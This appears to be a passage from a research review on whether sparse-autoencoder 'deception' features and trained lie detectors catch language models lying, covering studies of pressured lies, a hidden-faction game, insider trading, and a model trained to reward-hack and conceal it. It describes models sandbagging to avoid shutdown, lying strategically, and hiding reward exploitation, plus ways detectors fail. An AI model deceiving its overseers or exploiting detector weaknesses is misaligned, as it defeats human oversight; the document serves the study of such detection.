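Researchers in training programs at Anthropic and MATS built a public set of such lies for *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar et al., 2026). The dataset contains about 200,000 labeled examples from eight families of open models. The researchers first asked a model a question neutrally to record its belief, then asked it again under pressure. If the answers conflicted, GPT-5 judged whether the second was a lie, using all the available information about the true answer.

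The 12 settings use different kinds of pressure. In one, a chess program faces permanent shutdown if its rating rises above 1,200, and it picks a worse move than it otherwise would. In another, a company representative has to explain a recall of contaminated pills and blames the packaging. Other settings get models to agree with a user's mistake or to invent a reason for an answer they copied from a hint.

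These data meet the requirement of a contrary belief better than most, but the labels are uncertain. GPT-5 changed about 25% of the original labels. It agreed with a human annotator on 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the kind of lie, but the check covered at most ten cases of each kind. Label errors limit how well any feature can appear to perform. If 10% of the labels in each group were wrong, a perfect feature would seem to miss 10% of lies and to be active on 10% of honest answers.

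The published pairs also differ in ways besides honesty, and a feature could respond to those differences instead. The chess prompt that leads to a lie mentions shutdown and deletion, while the honest version says only that the program is strong. In another pair, the honest answer is the single word "Yes" and the lie is a paragraph. Some debate prompts instruct the model to lie. A feature test that uses this collection should leave out those debates and compare honest and dishonest answers to the same pressured prompt where both exist.

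Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models to answer whether a transcript contained a lie. They didn't test SAE features, but their results show why selection and testing should use different kinds of lies. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds used in training, but was only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, barely better than asking a model without this training. A detector trained on false claims of being unable to draw with text characters worked on deliberately bad chess, which is also feigned inability, but one trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that similar surface form predicted success on new kinds of lies better than their categories of lies did.

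Contrastive selection could fail in the same way. Features selected using examples of feigned inability may only track phrases like "I can't", and testing them on more such examples would not reveal this.

### "Deception" features during a game

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of automatic deception labels on lying models, though the test is small. It adapted a party game in which players belong to secret factions. Each model received a ready-made transcript of five rounds and the start of a sixth. The model played the hidden leader of the minority faction, which would win if the other players elected that leader president. Two players demanded to know which side the model was on. The rules forbade lying in speeches, but nobody enforced them.

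All 38 models lied about their faction at least once, though Grok 3 did so in only 2 of 10 trials. The rates are rough because the number of trials ranged from 2 to 30 per model. The prompt told the models to play "ruthlessly to win", so the experiment shows lying for an assigned goal rather than spontaneous lying.

DeLeeuw and colleagues then searched the automatic labels of Gemma Scope features for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "manipulation", and examined the features they found.

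| Feature | Subject of the label | During most of the lies |
|---|---|---|
| 14971 | Deception and betrayal | Inactive |
| 1741 | Falsehoods in political speech | Inactive |
| 6442 | Deception and manipulation | Inactive |
| 10248 | Misinformation in the news | Inactive |
| 5665 | Secrecy in interactions | Active |

The four inactive features were also inactive on selected transcripts in which a simulated stock trader hides its use of inside information from its managers.

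DeLeeuw and colleagues offer two explanations. The automatic labels may be wrong, or the features may not capture how the model produces strategic lies, perhaps because that process is spread over many features. The labels could also be right about the text that activates the features, and wrong only when read as claims about the model's own conduct. For example, a feature that is active on novels about betrayal is correctly labeled "deception and betrayal", even if it is inactive while the model betrays someone.

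Another possible explanation is that the model represents its bluffs as good play rather than as deception, since bluffing is in the spirit of the game. The same features might behave differently when a model lies to a user about a failed refund.

The paper gives too little detail to choose between these explanations. It describes the features as dormant but doesn't give activations for the prompt and the speech separately. The prompt contains "deception" and "lying" several times, so a feature that simply detects those words should be active there and inactive in the speech. A feature that is inactive on both can't be such a detector. DeLeeuw and colleagues also don't compare lies with honest speeches from the same game. The whole game is about secret roles, so without that comparison the active "secrecy" feature is weak evidence of anything.

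Steering adds little evidence about whether the labels are accurate, because a feature can recognize deception in text without helping to produce it. DeLeeuw and colleagues turned more than 100 features of Llama 3.3 70B up or down, including one labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", and the model kept lying about its faction. The same method did stop the model from mentioning bananas. In one exception, turning up a feature labeled "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it was otherwise honest.

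"The Secret Agenda" provides evidence against using a few deception labels to tell when a model is lying. A feature whose label doesn't mention deception, like the "internal conflicts" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, could still track the model's lies.

### Positive results that wording could explain

Other studies started from the models' answers instead of the labels and found features that differed between honest and dishonest conditions. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B whether factual statements were true. One prompt called the model honest and asked it to assess the statement correctly. Another called it dishonest, told it to "always be deceptive", and asked it to assess the statement incorrectly. A neutral prompt did neither.

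On simple affirmative statements, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% with the truthful prompt to 10% with the deceptive one. In some layers, a single feature almost completely separated the two prompts. One feature in layer 16 was active almost only after the truthful prompt, and one in layer 32 was active almost only after the deceptive prompt.

Wording alone could explain this separation, because every deceptive prompt contains "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly" and no truthful prompt does. The neutral control prompt produced nearly the same average activity as the truthful prompt, so the words "honest" and "truthful" had little effect. But this control doesn't separate the effect of the word "dishonest" from the effect of preparing a false answer.

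Two more prompts would help, since a feature for deception should be inactive on both. "You must never be dishonest or deceptive, and never assess a statement incorrectly" uses words about deception but is an instruction to tell the truth. "Write 'False' if the statement is true and 'True' if it is false" openly reverses the answers, so nobody is deceived.

The existing data could also help show whether a feature tracks lying or the instruction to deceive. When told to deceive, Llama gave the correct answer on 32% of negated statements. A feature that tracks lying should be less active on those answers than on the incorrect ones, while a feature that tracks the instruction should be equally active on both.

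*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) has a similar problem with wording. Lim, Leow and Chia gave Qwen3-4B a random string and told it to keep the string hidden, and then a user asked for it. They called a response deceptive if it withheld the string. To find the features responsible, they started from prompt words such as "hidden", "private" and "confidential" and traced which features these words influenced as the model produced its answer.

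This produced a list of 112 "deception" features. More than two dozen are labeled simply "secret", and only two labels contain the word "deception". The list also contains repeats, such as feature 95840 in layer 8, which appears under three names.

Turning down the ten most common features made the model reveal the string in every case where it had withheld it. Turning down two features, for secrets and for obscuring information, had the same effect every time, compared with 46% of the time on average for other pairs. So the features matter for this behavior, but the behavior is obedience to an instruction that contains "hidden". If turning down a feature for "hidden" makes the model overlook that instruction, the model will reveal the string whether or not it has any representation of deception.

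The results of the reverse test are also more mixed than one would expect if the features controlled deception. Turning the ten features up made the model withhold the string in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but also made it reveal the string in half of the cases where it had withheld it. A better test of the labels would give the model a reason to withhold the string without using any word for secrecy. For example, the prompt could say "Only the night shift uses this code" and the user could be from the day shift.

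"The Secret Agenda" also reports a positive result. DeLeeuw and colleagues wrote 149 prompts that tempted a model to trade on inside information, and looked for features that differed between answers that made the trade and answers that refused. The features separated the two groups fairly clearly, even without their labels. But in Llama 8B, the smaller model examined, the most distinctive features had labels about quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code that executes trades. Only the answers that made the trade contained an order with a quantity, so the features may distinguish an order form from a refusal. The test also doesn't isolate lying, because making an illegal trade is not in itself a lie.

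The positive result with the most controls comes from an independent researcher, who studied a version of Llama 3.3 70B from a public replication of an Anthropic experiment. The model was trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers and to conceal this when asked. For each of 3,573 questions, the researcher compared the average activity of layer 50 features over an answer that conceals the behavior and one that confesses it. Of 65,536 features, 43 differed between the two kinds of answer at a significance threshold of $0.05/65{,}536 \approx 7.6 \times 10^{-7}$, which corrects for the number of features tested.

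Two of these features appear to respond to stock phrases, judging by the text that activates them. One is often active on phrases like "As an AI language model, I'm designed to", and the other on praise for the question. Such phrases are common in evasive answers but also appear in many honest ones.

In one of three controls, the researcher tested the concealment features on 57,000 other examples from the same project, which were not about concealment, and found no difference between good and bad answers. So the features don't respond to just any such contrast, though they could still respond to phrases that are rare in those examples. In another control, averaging over the whole conversation also removed the difference, but this is hard to interpret because a long prompt shared by both answers dilutes any difference between them.

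The most informative control was the same analysis on the original Llama, which had not been trained to conceal. The table gives the difference between concealing and confessing answers in each model.

| Feature | Trained model | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| 33404 | 0.0168 | About 0 |
| 6725 (self-description) | 0.0122 | 0.0015 |
| 53054 (praise for the question) | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |
| 57634 (missed the strict threshold) | 0.0171 | 0.0283 |

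The original model had nothing to conceal, so its differences must come from the text. Wording can therefore account for about half of the difference for feature 53054 and all of it for feature 57634. Without the training, wording accounts for little of the difference for feature 6725 and none for feature 33404. But the training taught the model to prefer these concealing answers, so a feature could respond to familiar or preferred text rather than to concealment.

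A more basic limit is that, according to the published code, the model read each finished answer without the question, so it was reading a concealment rather than deciding to conceal something. The model also may not hold the belief that the concealing answers deny, since Cooney and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B has a limited ability to report on itself. A stronger test would have the model write its own answers, keep the question in the context, and average only over the answer. Adding "That's an excellent question" to the confessions and deleting it from the concealments would then directly test the effect of that wording.

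### When a combination works and no single feature does

A dictionary as a whole could contain information about lies that the results for single features don't show. To test this, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained classifiers on all 131,072 features of an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B, and on the model's dense activity at the same layer. Most of the classifiers learned from 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration. The test data came from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies and honest answers from open models.

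The table gives AUCs for a simple linear classifier, with dense activity first and SAE features second. In the last two columns, the classifier uses the model's activity after an added question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in.

| Kind of lie | Trained on other lies, reading the answer | Trained on other lies, reading after the question | Trained on the same kind, reading after the question |
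|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.48 / 0.46 | 0.92 / 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 / 0.46 | 0.58 / 0.56 | 0.77 / 0.78 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| Denying dangerous knowledge | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.43 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.76 |

SAE features did about as well as dense activity or slightly worse, so the SAE kept most of what a linear classifier can use but did not make lies easier to find. Classifiers trained on other lies were close to guessing in most cases, with either kind of input. The AUC of 0.31 is worse than guessing, since the classifier gave honest answers a higher lie score than lies 69% of the time. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents these denials in the opposite way from ordinary fabrications. Some labels may also be wrong,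 because Cooney and colleagues found errors in the part of Liars' Bench about dangerous questions.

Training on the same kind of lie raised the AUC to between 0.61 and 0.92, which is possible even if no single feature is a good detector. The classifier computes a weighted sum of activations,

$$s = b + \sum_i w_i h_i$$

and many weak signals can add up. Suppose 50 features each differ between lies and honest answers by a Cohen's $d$ of 0.3, and that their values are independent and follow bell curves. One feature then has an AUC of

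$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.58$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the sum, the difference grows 50-fold but the random variation only $\sqrt{50}$-fold, so the AUC becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.3\sqrt{50}}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.93$$

Real features are not independent, so the gain is usually smaller. A combination can also work because its features cover different cases. For example, ten features that are each active on a different tenth of all lies would together detect every lie, although each alone would miss 90% of them.

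A weighted sum of features can miss lies because lying is a mismatch between what the model believes and what it asserts. Let $k$ be $+1$ if the model believes a statement and $-1$ if it doesn't, and let $a$ be $+1$ if it asserts the statement and $-1$ if it denies it. The model lies when $ka = -1$, and no weighted sum of $k$ and $a$ can separate the two lying combinations from the two honest ones. A classifier needs the product $ka$ or a feature that already represents the mismatch. Moustafa and colleagues also tried a classifier with such products. Its AUC, averaged over the four kinds of lies, was about 0.05 higher than the simple classifier's, so missing products explain little of the failure on new lies.

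A classifier that combines several features can detect lies even if the features' labels are wrong. If most lies in its training data are denials, for example, a feature labeled "deception" may receive a large weight because it responds to denials. To find out whether the feature contributes anything, researchers can remove it, retrain the classifier, and compare the two versions on a kind of lie that neither was trained on.
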